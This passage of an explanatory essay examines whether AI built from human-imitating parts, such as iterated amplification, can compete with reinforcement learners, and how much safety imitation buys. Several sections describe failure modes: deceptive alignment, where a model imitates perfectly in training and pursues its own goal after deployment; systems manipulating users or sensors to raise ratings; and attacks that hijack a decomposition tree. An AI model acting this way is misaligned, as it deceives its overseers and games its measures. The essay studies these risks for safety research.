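# The competitiveness of AI systems built from human-imitating parts

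## What does it mean to build a powerful AI from parts that imitate people?

AI safety researchers call a system aligned when it is trying to do what its users want. One family of proposals for building aligned, very capable systems starts by imitating human reasoning. Developers train a model to do what a person would do with a small piece of a problem, set many copies of the model to work on many pieces, and combine the results into an answer that no person could have reached alone. Proponents hope the combined system will keep the motives of the people it imitates and exceed their abilities. The best-known of these proposals is iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

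A developer could instead train a single model directly on results. If that gives a much stronger system for the same money, few developers may choose the safer design. Splitting the problem and relying on imitation could each make the safer design less capable, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

### One task, trained two ways

In imitation learning, a model learns to predict or reproduce what a person does. To teach a robot to fold a T-shirt, for example, a person steers its arms through the fold many times while the system records the camera images and the movements. The model then learns to predict the person's next movement from the images. What counts as a good fold is implicit in the recordings, and nobody states it to the model.

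The robotics company Physical Intelligence has trained a robot on this task both ways. Its *π∗0.6* (2025), an account for general readers, explains how imitation fails. When the robot makes a small mistake, such as putting the gripper in slightly the wrong spot, the scene in front of it differs a little from anything in the recordings. The next mistake therefore tends to be bigger, and the errors compound. It is fairly easy to get such a robot to succeed half the time but very hard to get it to succeed every time. In addition, a policy trained by imitation can at best perform as well as its demonstrations, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) note in *π∗0.6*, the research paper on the same robot.

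Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for the final result, regardless of the steps that led to it. Here the robot practises by itself and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In the scoring that Amin and colleagues use, the robot loses one point for every time step, a success ends the attempt with no further deduction, and a failure brings a large penalty. A successful fold that takes T steps scores −T, so the fastest successful fold scores highest. Deciding which movements deserve the credit is hard, because a bad grip early on may not spoil the fold until much later. The researchers therefore train a second model to predict, at each moment, how many steps remain until success. They label each movement good or bad by comparing its consequences with the prediction, train the robot on both kinds, and ask it for good movements at run time.

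Two rounds of practice folding T-shirts, with 300 attempts in each and no human corrections, raised the robot's number of successful folds per hour by 50%. A stricter test started from a position in which the earlier version often failed, and required the collar to end up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot passed this test 97% of the time.

The comparison is imperfect. The earlier version had learned only from human demonstrations, but part of its training had already sorted the demonstrated movements into better and worse. Compounding errors are also mainly a problem for machines that act continually on the world, and Physical Intelligence considers them less serious for a model that produces a fixed output such as text. The difference in what the person contributes does carry over to other tasks. An imitator learns the steps from a person, whereas a model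 trained on outcomes gets only a judgment of the result and can find steps that no person would have taken.

That freedom produces the extra capability, but it also worries safety researchers. For most important goals, nobody can write down the right score, so developers use a measurable proxy that usually tracks the goal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user-reported satisfaction to stand in for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises the ratings may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly.

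### Iterated amplification, step by step

Both methods fail on some tasks, such as setting economic policy, where nobody can demonstrate excellent policy and the results take years to appear. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes IDA's target as tasks that people can neither solve directly nor write a suitable reward function for. Christiano and colleagues proposed building the training signal for such tasks out of smaller ones.

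Their procedure needs a person, H, and a model, X, which learns to answer questions. Four processes run side by side:

1. H receives a question Q and, before answering, writes a subquestion Q₁ that would help. A copy of X answers it with A₁. H reads that, asks Q₂, and so on for a fixed number of subquestions, k. Then H writes an answer A to the original question. The system stores the whole transcript: Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A.
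2. A second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to predict what H does, meaning which subquestion H would ask next and what answer H would write at the end.
3. H′ takes H's place. Together with copies of X it works through a large supply of new questions, and each one yields a pair, Q and A.
4. X trains on those pairs and learns to go from Q to A directly.

Amplification lets a person, or a model of a person, answer questions with the help of many copies of the current model. Distillation trains one fast model to reproduce the output of that slower, larger team. Iterated amplification alternates the two, so that each newly distilled model becomes a better assistant for the next round.

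H′ is needed because human time is scarce. It learns only to split questions and combine answers, a much smaller job than X's, so according to the paper it should need far less human data than learning the whole task would. It must keep learning throughout training, because the subanswers that H responds to change as X improves.

At the start, X answers at random, so H can answer only questions easy enough to handle unaided. X learns to copy those answers. H can then give easy subquestions to X and so get slightly harder questions right, which X learns in turn. At each stage, H with several copies of X does a little better than X alone, and X learns from the better answers. The paper argues that ten copies working together still provide a useful training signal if they do only 10% better than one copy. The copies do not have to work at the same time, and they have no careers or rivalries,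 so in these respects coordinating them should be easier than running a human organisation.

This loop resembles the one used to train AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go. In AlphaGo Zero, a search through possible moves improved on the neural network's first guess, and the network then learned to predict what the search would choose. The rules of Go determine who has won, but iterated amplification has no such outside check. What counts as a good answer is implicit in how H decides to combine the subanswers.

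The finished X stands in for an enormous tree of work, in which H splits a question, someone else splits each piece again, and so on. Nobody ever builds that tree. Each round of training carries out only one step of splitting, because X has already learned to do the work of the levels below, and after training X answers without splitting the question. Training takes more computation than ordinary supervised learning, since every example requires several calls to X and H′ (in the paper's toy experiments, computation per question roughly doubled), but running the finished X takes no more than running any other model of its size.

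Christiano and colleagues rely on this. They concede that dividing an interesting problem and solving the parts independently can be "much less efficient" than considering it whole. But X does not have to work that way, and it may end up using a method quite different from H's, including shortcuts that consider the whole problem at once.

### Two transit systems, two levels of questions

The paper's worked example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transit. A model that imitated human judgements about such designs would inherit judgements that may be far from optimal. A model trained on how transit systems turn out would have to wait ten years for each new data point. Under iterated amplification, H might begin by asking for a comparison of usefulness, a comparison of total cost and a search for risks. Usefulness and cost then split again:

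- Which design is more useful?
  - Which needs does each one serve well or badly?
  - How many passengers can each carry, and how many are likely to come?
  - How fast and how reliable will each be?
- Which design costs more in total?
  - How do the construction costs compare?
  - How do the maintenance costs compare over the years?
  - What are the costs that are not financial, such as disruption and lost space in the city?
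  - How should costs now weigh against costs later?

The questions at the lower level are still large, and the paper divides them further. Whoever estimates construction costs, for instance, can look for comparable projects, estimate what those cost, and work out how this project differs.

Answers return by the same route, and H combines them. Some of this work is close to arithmetic, but much of it involves value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable or how much a harm in the distant future matters. There is no external score to settle these, so H has to decide, and the authors hope that X will learn the values along with the skill.

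The designers must also train X on questions that cover everything H might ask while working through a larger question. If X were trained only on broad comparisons between transit systems, it would be useless as an assistant, because H's subquestions concern maintenance budgets and waiting times.

### The ideal behind the procedure

Iterated amplification aims at an ideal called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". HCH(Q) is the answer a person H gives to a question Q when H can put further questions to HCH. Written out in full, this definition describes an endless tree of copies of H, each able to delegate to more copies. A real X falls short of HCH when H′ mispredicts H or X fails to reproduce the team's answers, and also because training stops after finitely many rounds.

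*Factored Cognition*, the project page of Ought, a research non-profit that had Christiano on its board, describes a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and up to 100 assistants who are fast copies of you. Each assistant also has 15 minutes of subjective time, but you get their answers at once. If every assistant has 100 assistants, and each of those has 100 more, the tree contains just over a million people. Together they do about 125 years of full-time work, although none of them thinks about anything for longer than 15 minutes.

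The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that people can split hard thinking into small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. If it is true, such a tree can think well. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short summary of the method, divides the hypothesis into two assumptions. A person given a piece of the task must be able to name its smaller parts, and a person must be able to do the smallest parts outright. Its example is the defence of a computer network. H splits the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways those attacks might interact, and at the bottom someone decides whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. Whoever takes on the piece about interactions needs to know something about both of the others.

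Ought itself treated the hypothesis as open. In its talk *Factored Cognition* (2018), Ought asked whether people working in short, isolated stretches can match one person working over a long time, for essentially all important tasks. It then asked whether a large enough tree could beat every other systematic way of solving problems. The tree can in principle run any algorithm, because its members can pass intermediate results to one another much as the parts of a computer program do. If the tree failed, it would therefore be because no combination of 15-minute tasks had come up with the right method, even though the tree could have carried it out.

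The same talk gives reasons to hope that the design would be safe by construction, meaning that its safety would come from how developers build it rather than from later testing and correction. Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, and training on results shapes this only indirectly. In a system made of human-like reasoning steps, a bad outcome would have to come from a sequence of steps that people endorse. Ought called this "far from a guarantee" but a much better starting point. In each round, if X behaves like a trustworthy person, then H with several copies of X amounts to a trustworthy person with trustworthy assistants, and a model that faithfully reproduces their answers should be trustworthy too. This argument depends heavily on how faithful the copy is. Distillation keeps the tree's answers but discards its steps, so nothing in the training data forces X to reach those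 answers for the same reasons. Ought expected distillation to need more than plain imitation, including ways for the overseers to inspect the new model's internals. Whether even a good imitation of a person would be safe is a separate dispute.

### Two costs that can come apart

The alignment tax is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up by choosing the more aligned method. Iterated amplification could impose this tax in two ways.

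The decomposition cost comes from splitting the task. Suppose the best transit plan depends on noticing that a cheap site for a depot would make a different route possible. The copy that compares construction costs has information about the site, but the copy that compares routes does not, and H sees only a short answer from each, so H misses the plan. Since X is trained on H's answers, the plan is missing from its training data too, and X may not recover it even though it can consider the whole problem at once.

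Part of the system's competitive disadvantage comes from limiting each piece to what people would do. A person forecasting passenger numbers uses methods that people know, whereas a model rewarded for accurate forecasts may find patterns that no planner would look for. A tree of models that imitate planners can find those patterns only through steps a planner would take.

Imitation and decomposition can each put a system at a disadvantage without the other, so evidence that one does is not evidence that the other does. The T-shirt robot that learns from demonstrations has only the disadvantage of imitation, because it does the whole job in one piece. A system can also have only the disadvantage of decomposition if H and the copies of X grade X's answers instead of writing answers for X to copy, and X learns by reinforcement to earn high grades. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many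 important applications would work this way. Ought put it more strongly in notes added later to its 2018 talk, saying that imitation is easier to explain but that a competitive system, one that does roughly what the best less aligned system can do at roughly the same cost, probably needs reinforcement learning. Switching to reinforcement learning would ease the disadvantage of imitation, but the disadvantage of decomposition would remain because the graders still work in pieces. The developer would also lose the part of the safety argument that relied on every step being one a person would take.

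## What would such a system have to match, and how is a shortfall measured?

The alignment tax is always relative to some unaligned alternative. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum where much of this debate took place, describes the two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, and if it is at its maximum, aligning the system removes all of its performance. The earliest use of the term in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is from a 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

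To put a figure on the tax, a researcher has to choose the unaligned alternative and decide which costs matter.

### The rival

In March 2018 Christiano described one such alternative, which he called an unaligned benchmark. He wanted a particular algorithm in mind so that he could work out how it would cause trouble and then look for a safer variant. The algorithm he chose is a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict its surroundings and plans by trying out actions inside those predictions. Three kinds of training run in parallel:

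- A policy learns to propose actions, and a value function learns to estimate how well things will go from a given point. Both train on the results of a tree search through possible sequences of actions, much as in AlphaGo Zero and its successor, AlphaZero.
- A generative model learns to predict what the system's sensors will show after each action, so that the search has something to look ahead into.
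- A reward function learns to predict human scores. People look at the action sequences that seem most promising to the system, together with the predicted observations, and rate them.

Given the transit problem, this system would search for long sequences of planning decisions whose predicted results people would rate highly. No step has to resemble anything a planner would do. Christiano thought it plausible that, with very powerful networks, such a system could decisively outcompete humans.

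He also thought it unsafe. Once the plans are too complicated for people to follow, they can judge only what the sensors show, and it is often easier to control that than to improve the world. Many different networks could also perform well in training while learning goals that nobody intended.

Christiano treats the benchmark as what alignment researchers have to compete with. He argues that the further a safe system falls short of it, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on aligned AI and take the risk.

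The benchmark suggests what a safe version would need. H working with several copies of X would have to improve on X about as much in each round as tree search improves on the policy. This team's judgements of a plan would have to be at least as useful for training as the scores that the reward function predicts. The safe version would have to do both without using many more resources, even counting the extra training needed to stop the model from behaving badly in unfamiliar situations. Christiano considered all of this unfinished research. He did not yet have techniques that would reliably eliminate bad behaviour, or even a satisfactory definition of it.

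### Can amplification keep up with a search?

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), an online thread, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and persistent critic of the plan, won half the money. One of his questions was how amplification could match a reinforcement learner on problems that require creative insight. People cannot observe how their own insights arise, so H cannot break the process into subquestions. If H instead has the copies try every possibility, the work grows exponentially.

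A search for a string of zeros and ones that meets some condition has 1,024 candidates at length 10 and more than a million at length 20. Christiano compared this problem to AlphaZero's, which cannot explore its whole tree of moves either and instead looks a little deeper in each round of training. Another participant described how amplification could do the same. A team searches all the strings of length 10, and a system, X, learns from the results to solve such problems faster, perhaps by recognising branches that never contain a solution. The next team uses X to skip those branches in longer strings, so it can search length 20 in far fewer than a million trials.

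Wei Dai found a gap in this, which is that X may have learned a shortcut it cannot pass on. For example, it may have learned that the first digit of a solution nearly always depends on whether some number in the question is odd or even. A copy of X that is given a longer problem splits it in two, and assigns one assistant to find a solution starting with 0 and another to find one starting with 1. The shortcut is now useless, because the question already fixes the first digit. The proposed repair was to also train X to estimate how likely a partial string is to lead to a solution, and to search the likelier half first. This reduces the average time but not the worst case, and it works only for shortcuts that help with that estimate. Its proposer was not sure that it solved the problem entirely.

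Christiano was confident that amplification could reproduce the search if safety were no concern, because the two procedures would then have the same structure. He considered it difficult to do this without introducing optimisation towards bad ends.

### An overhead that shrinks

When someone else in the thread asked how much overhead would doom the approach, Christiano said he was aiming for sublinear overhead. If the unaligned system needs resources C and the aligned one needs an extra E, then E divided by C should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. He would be pessimistic if E stayed at a constant multiple of C, such as one or ten times, with the degree of pessimism depending on the multiple. Evidence for such a constant overhead would have qualified for the prize. He would consider it "doom" if E grew faster than C.

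The table works this out for three invented rules. Each percentage is the extra cost as a share of the base cost.

| Extra cost | Base cost 100 | Base cost 10,000 | Base cost 1,000,000 | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × √(base cost) | 100% | 10% | 1% | Success |
| 10 × base cost | 1,000% | 1,000% | 1,000% | Pessimistic |
| Base cost × √(base cost) ÷ 100 | 10% | 100% | 1,000% | Doom |

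At a baseline of 100, the rule that ends in doom looks the best of the three. A measurement on one small system is therefore weak evidence of whether a method meets this standard, and researchers need measurements at several scales. For instance, iterated amplification doubled the computation per question in its toy experiments. If that doubling persisted at every scale, it would be a constant overhead equal to the baseline, though only for training.

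Some safety work costs little more for a larger model. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gives the example of InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that went on software, staff and human ratings, and a model ten times larger would have needed a similar effort.

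Imitation can produce the opposite trend. In an earlier essay, Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, Christiano considers a car that learns to drive by copying an expert. People take a few hundred milliseconds to react to brake lights, so the car learns to wait too. This hardly matters while learning algorithms are weak. As they improve, a car trained on the goals of driving reacts faster, but the imitator keeps its delay. The essay also sets a looser standard than the 2018 thread. Christiano would welcome a method that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, which is strictly a constant factor, though a tiny one.

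Christiano defends the strict version in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. He argues that it is fairly easy to tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive one will be. A safety plan that forbids some technique, for example, clearly cannot compete in general, but nobody can say in advance how far behind it will fall. Researchers who settle for "probably good enough" are therefore likely to be too optimistic. He adds that an uncompetitive method works only if everyone agrees to use it. He admits the standard may be impossible to meet, in which case he wants to know exactly why. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he cares more about matching unaligned AI than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research group, does.

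### Better, cheaper or sooner

Sublinear overhead treats cost as a single quantity, but a system can match its rivals in one respect and fall short in another. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes three properties. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive if developers can finish it sooner than the rivals or not much later. He rates iterated amplification as decently date-competitive but weaker on cost and performance. He calls these ratings "mere hot takes" and gives little argument for them, but they illustrate how much the verdict depends on whether developers are competing on performance, cost or date.

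In his fast scenario, a single AI system or a single lab's family of systems passes some threshold and then improves so rapidly that whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. Being first matters more than nearly anything else, so a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. Iterated amplification does well in this scenario because its weaker performance does no harm as long as it is above the threshold. Its cost is a minor problem, since the first project able to build such a system could probably attract enormous investment.

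In Kokotajlo's gradual scenario, the world economy accelerates over several decades and billions of AI agents come to dominate it. The designs with the best combination of performance and cost gain control, and a head start hardly matters. Iterated amplification would do badly here, because Kokotajlo rates it as strong on its head start but weak on performance and cost. In a third scenario, powerful factions fight a long, mostly cold conflict in which the cleverest strategy wins. Each side needs the most capable AI advisers it can get and can afford to overpay for them, so only performance matters.

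Leike, much like Kokotajlo, distinguishes a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax. Developers have usually measured lost performance as a drop in benchmark scores. Anthropic still included such a check in alignment experiments in 2026, which paired each alignment failure with safety benchmarks to improve on, held-out safety benchmarks, and a set of capability benchmarks. But a two-point drop on a benchmark is hard to express as a cost. Leike instead proposes measuring the performance tax as the extra computation the aligned model needs at run time to match the unaligned model's performance. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on one task in ten, the tax is 30%, counting only the three extra answers (Leike's own figure is 40%, which counts all four).

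This tax can be negative. Pretrained language models are hard to use because they are not trained to help. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The tolerable alignment tax depends on the use. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but he considers a tenfold or even hundredfold tax potentially acceptable for an AI that does alignment research, which does not compete for customers. If the research would cost 1% of the price of developing the next model, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%. An iterated-amplification system that failed commercially could therefore still help make its successors safe, provided the research is ready before the next model is.

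### Hubinger's verdict

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by MIRI researcher Hubinger, uses two more practical tests instead of comparing the system with a rival.

A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. A system can pass both tests and still be slower to build and somewhat less capable than the best unaligned one. But it has to be useful because, as Hubinger points out, doing nothing is also safe.

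He applies the tests to imitative amplification, his name for the version in which X copies the team's answers. He expects training by imitating human language, combined with techniques for learning from less data, to be competitive for highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. If most of the economic value of advanced AI lies in thinking and advising, being competitive on cognitive tasks is enough. His version also requires the team to inspect X regularly for deception, and training could stall if X's internals are too opaque to pass.

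He thinks X's performance depends on what HCH, the ideal tree of people, can do, because training pushes X towards HCH. Imitative amplification should be competitive if people can always break a hard task into easier ones, but it fails if the task needs flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce. A developer can train the people whose reasoning X will copy, so they need not be average.

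He then considers training X on the team's approval instead. This helps if people are better at recognising good ideas than at producing them, since X can propose ideas that no person would have had. But X may also learn to produce ideas that merely sound good. Developers will notice if such ideas fail quickly, but if they take years to fail, the method will at first look more competitive than it is.

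### How much of the rival counts?

Christiano's long-term aim is to find, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well. In 2018 he was trying to compete with only two techniques for the time being, AlphaZero-style systems and model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards without first learning to predict its surroundings.

Wei Dai doubted that this limit made sense. A capable reinforcement learner will presumably learn to run arbitrary computations, and could then build or emulate any other kind of AI. So on one natural reading, competing with reinforcement learning means competing with every kind of AI. He saw no clear line between the thinking an agent has learned to do and the further techniques it has adopted.

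Christiano required a safe counterpart only for the learning algorithm that produces the agent, not for anything the agent later decides to use. He excluded problems that a trustworthy person, a very clever person or a large group of people would also face. For example, an aligned AI might have to decide whether to build a more powerful successor by a method that nobody has made safe. People in its place would face the same decision, so he left it out. He accepted that humanity could solve his version of the problem and still die because its AI failed to solve the next one.

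Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed most sharply over translation. Christiano treats learning from human translators as a separate technique with its own difficulties, and does not promise to match it. Wei Dai replied that rivals would not limit themselves this way, and that a design should perform at least as well as minor variations of itself, such as iterated amplification with larger pieces. Combining techniques raises a similar difficulty, because two techniques might each have a safe counterpart while a system that uses both has none. Christiano planned to make one technique safe, then the other, then the combination, starting with whatever developers seemed likely to use.

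The narrower target is reasonable for a researcher because it allows progress on one algorithm at a time. But a developer deciding what to deploy will compare the safe system with every available alternative, as Wei Dai does. Systems that combine algorithms also now exist. The language models that Leike describes first learn to predict text and then train by reinforcement learning on human judgements, so a safe counterpart to reinforcement learning alone would replace only part of what made them capable. Iterated amplification could, however, start from the same pretrained model.

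### One system under each standard

Suppose a company builds an iterated-amplification system that plans transit networks as well as the best reinforcement learner. The amplification system costs twice as much to train, comes out six months later and cannot control a robot arm.

Christiano would want to see how the extra training cost changes over the next few generations. If it fell from 100% to 30% and then 5%, he would consider the method on course to succeed, but if it stayed at 100%, he would be pessimistic. He would count the robot arm against the system, since the rival algorithm could have learned to control one. For Kokotajlo, the system is performance-competitive at planning but not cost-competitive, and the six-month delay is fatal in his fast scenario and almost irrelevant in his gradual one. Hubinger would ask whether the company had started with more than six months' lead and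 whether its customers wanted plans or robots. Leike would record no performance tax on planning, because the system needs no extra computation at run time to match its rival, but he would record a heavy development tax and a half-year delay. Wei Dai would look for any other method, or mixture of methods, that would let a competitor plan better.

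## How much safety does imitating people buy?

All five standards measure what a developer gives up by choosing the safer system, but whether the sacrifice is worthwhile also depends on how much safer that system is. A developer might reasonably accept a large tax if imitating people removes most of the risk of a catastrophe, but even a 1% tax brings very little safety in return if an imitator is nearly as dangerous as a model trained on results.

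### The copycat

The simplest imitator is what Christiano calls a copycat, an agent that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does that. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, he says its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". A copycat will not make an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place, so nobody has to list the possible disasters or write a score that penalises them.

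Christiano thinks imitating people can work even when people are bad at the task, because the AI can imitate a person who has another AI to help. This is the idea behind amplification. He also thinks predicting a person need not be a roundabout way to make a plan, because the predictor can use a planning algorithm wherever that helps it guess which plan the person would choose.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a similar case for very advanced systems. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. An advanced imitation learner is likely to imitate people well, and a model that took control and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Cohen and Hutter therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts extinction. Because training pushes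 the model towards being indistinguishable from people, which is a safe target, an account of how this goes wrong has to be plausible at every step.

Cohen and Hutter reply to six such accounts. In one, the AI researcher David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "do this as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do this as a person would". An imitator might therefore learn the simpler rule, and doing something as well as possible could include seizing every resource that might help. Cohen and Hutter answer that even the most painstaking human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure a result, so the training data are evidence against the simpler rule. Even if that rule fitted the data in a few special contexts, the model would need a cumbersome combination of rules that had it act optimally in those contexts and like a person in all the others.

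This answer is strongest for an ideal predictor that weighs every explanation against all the data. A neural network learns gradually, and it might acquire a general ability to plan before it acquires the laziness and caution that limit planning in people. It would then plan more ambitiously than anyone it imitates for part of its training. A developer who finishes training before deploying the model avoids much of this danger, provided the data cover the situations the model will face.

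Yudkowsky's 2023 version starts from the fact that a model able to imitate people's planning must contain an ability to plan. Using that ability might reveal that controlling people is a good way to achieve most goals. Cohen and Hutter point out that a planning routine needs a goal, available actions and a model of their effects, and returns only a plan. If the routine works out which emails would get a batch of computers manufactured, the result is values in the machine's memory. The computers get made only if something sends those emails, and Yudkowsky's argument contains no reason to think the imitator would send them.

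Hubinger and colleagues described a subtler danger in 2019, called deceptive alignment. A network trained to imitate people might come to contain an agent with its own goal, which imitates them perfectly during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a network must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the agent would help only by approving that part's output, and "a rock could do that". Training keeps adjusting the network to predict better, so it should gradually put the agent's share of the network to better use. They admit that this argument depends on the network's architecture and is not conclusive.

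Their conclusion is also narrow. It concerns only extinction, so an imitator could still lie or steal as people do. It also covers only models that imitate human beings. In iterated amplification, that describes H′, the stand-in for the person, but not X, which imitates a whole team. Nobody has ever planned a transit system with a million helpers, so the fact that no person has taken over the world is weak evidence about what such a team would do. The safety of X depends on what happens when the pieces combine.

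### Plain language models in combination

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an online post from December 2024, argues that systems built from human-imitating parts are relatively safe. A language model that learns by predicting human writing is under only weak pressure to surpass human ability. A developer can combine many calls to it into a more capable system, but each step still comes from a model trained only to produce a good next word. The steps are in ordinary language, which makes the system easier to monitor. Because the model isn't trained to plan ahead, it also has little incentive to deceive people strategically.

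The post accepts some reinforcement learning on human ratings, as long as this makes the model more helpful without making it much more capable. It objects to what it calls open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving hard problems. This encourages planning and does nothing to keep the model's abilities at human level. It also weakens the link between the model's written reasoning and whatever produces its answers, because the reward depends only on the final answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) gives this last worry some theoretical support by proving that reinforcement learning on checkable answers lets the language of written reasoning drift without limit, whereas supervised fine-tuning does not.

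In the comments on the post, its author insists that whether a system combines many calls to a model is a separate question from whether that model learned by open-ended reinforcement learning. The author thinks that combining calls is relatively safe and that most of the danger comes from giving up imitation.

One commenter disagreed. For any given level of ability, they would rather have a weak text model that reinforcement learning has taught to reason at length than a stronger one that does more of its work internally, where nobody can read it. The author replied that it is wrong to hold ability fixed, because the top priority is to stay below dangerous levels of ability.

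If imitation is safer mainly because it produces weaker systems, a developer who makes an imitator competitive will lose much of the safety along with the alignment tax. Only arguments about what the system is trying to do, such as Cohen and Hutter's, would still apply.

### The robot that always fails

Those arguments assume that the imitator imitates well, and Christiano's main objection to the copycat is that machines often cannot. In his example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to succeed, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

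The table shows how often the robot and the person would do the same thing if each made a separate attempt.

| What the robot does | How often it matches the person | How often it stacks the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | 100% |
| Stacks slowly half the time, otherwise fails | 2.5% | 50% |
| Always fails | 5% | 0% |

A robot built to match the person as often as possible will therefore knock the pile over every time. Other natural measures give the same result. A judge trying to tell the two apart can identify the robot at once from a ten-second stack, because the person never takes that long. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, adds up r(x) × log₂(r(x) ÷ p(x)) over every outcome x, where r(x) is the robot's probability of that outcome and p(x) is the person's. For a robot that always fails, this comes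 to log₂(1 ÷ 0.05), or about 4.3 bits. If the robot ever stacks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because p is zero for that outcome.

The user wants a slow, successful stack, which the person never does. Christiano concludes that a real imitator is not guaranteed to do only what its user would do, and that users should not want such a guarantee. The system's behavior will depend on how it approximates human behavior that it cannot reproduce exactly.

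One reply is to use a better prediction objective. Language models usually learn by a reversed version of the comparison, which scores the model on how much probability it gave to what the person did. A model can predict a three-second stack without having an arm fast enough to perform one. Its best forecast is a 95% chance of a quick success and a 5% chance of a collapse, and a forecast of certain failure would score very badly. With enough data and a good enough approximation, such a model should learn all of the person's behavior that it is capable of learning.

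This reply works better for language models than for robots, because a language model can write any sentence a person can. But it may not be able to work out which sentence the person would write. Suppose experts answer a question correctly 95% of the time and give up the other 5%, and the model can't tell which of 1,000 plausible answers is correct. Its best forecast gives each answer a probability of 0.095% and giving up a probability of 5%. If the developer has the model sample from this forecast, it will usually give a wrong answer. If the developer has it choose the most likely output, it will give up every time, much like the robot. The model might be able to find the answer by writing fifty lines of working where an expert needs one, but training it to imitate experts doesn't reward this, because no expert writes the fifty lines.

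Christiano's fallback is to replace direct imitation with maximisation. A person could rate how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour and the robot could learn to earn high ratings, or the robot could infer the goal behind the demonstrations and pursue that. Either way, stacking slowly counts as better than letting the stack collapse. But the robot is now optimising a score, so the developer again has to worry about it raising the score in ways nobody intended. When the essay appeared on Arbital, Christiano considered maximisation the sensible response and the only one researchers really understood, but he still thought it was worth trying to repair direct imitation.

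### Harmless steps can add up to any program

Even if each imitator works perfectly, the combined system can do things that none of its members would do. Eric Langlois raised this problem in *Prize for probable problems*, about a form of amplification in which each worker sees only a small part of any input. The restriction is for safety, because a long and cleverly written message might manipulate a person who reads all of it, but a few words of it probably won't. Christiano hoped this would make the team harder to corrupt than its members, which he called security amplification.

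Langlois pointed out that such a team can carry out any computation. He used the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a table of rules. The team can store the tape's contents in one place and the head's position in another. A worker who receives the current symbol and the machine's current state looks up the rule, which might be "write 0 and move right", and passes on the result. Each worker does harmless clerical work, but with enough steps the team can run any program, including one that designs a computer virus.

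Ought counted this ability as a strength of the tree, but it also means that an attacker could hide a program in a question and have the tree run it. Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker takes over software without adding any code, by stringing together fragments of the existing program. The computer executes only instructions that its programmers wrote, but in an order they never intended. A tree of people could fail in the same way, even if each step is one that a reasonable person would take.

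William Saunders, another participant, added that limiting what each worker sees may make the problem worse, because a worker who sees only one symbol cannot recognize an attack that someone reading the whole input might notice.

Langlois's argument shows what a tree could do, but he only suspected that a tree useful enough to answer general questions would be vulnerable in practice. An attacker would still have to find an input that works. Christiano awarded the argument $3,000 as a reason to think security amplification is harder than it looks, which is weaker than calling the approach doomed.

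Langlois also described a failure that can happen without an attacker. Turning amplification into a search is easy and tempting for H, who only has to ask for the likely outcome of an action, ask how good that outcome would be, and repeat this for many actions. The search fails if H sometimes misjudges outcomes. Suppose one transit plan in 1,000 is terrible but looks excellent to H. If H considers a single plan, the chance that it is one of these is 0.1%. If the copies of X propose 10,000 plans and H takes the one that looks best, about ten of the plans will be terrible ones that look excellent, and H will probably choose one of them unless excellent plans are common. The search therefore favours plans that H overrates, even though each of H's questions is sensible.

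Langlois expected amplification to bring modest gains in capability and a small loss of alignment that would grow with those gains. If he is right, the safety a developer gets from imitating people shrinks with each round of amplification.

### What training on results has produced

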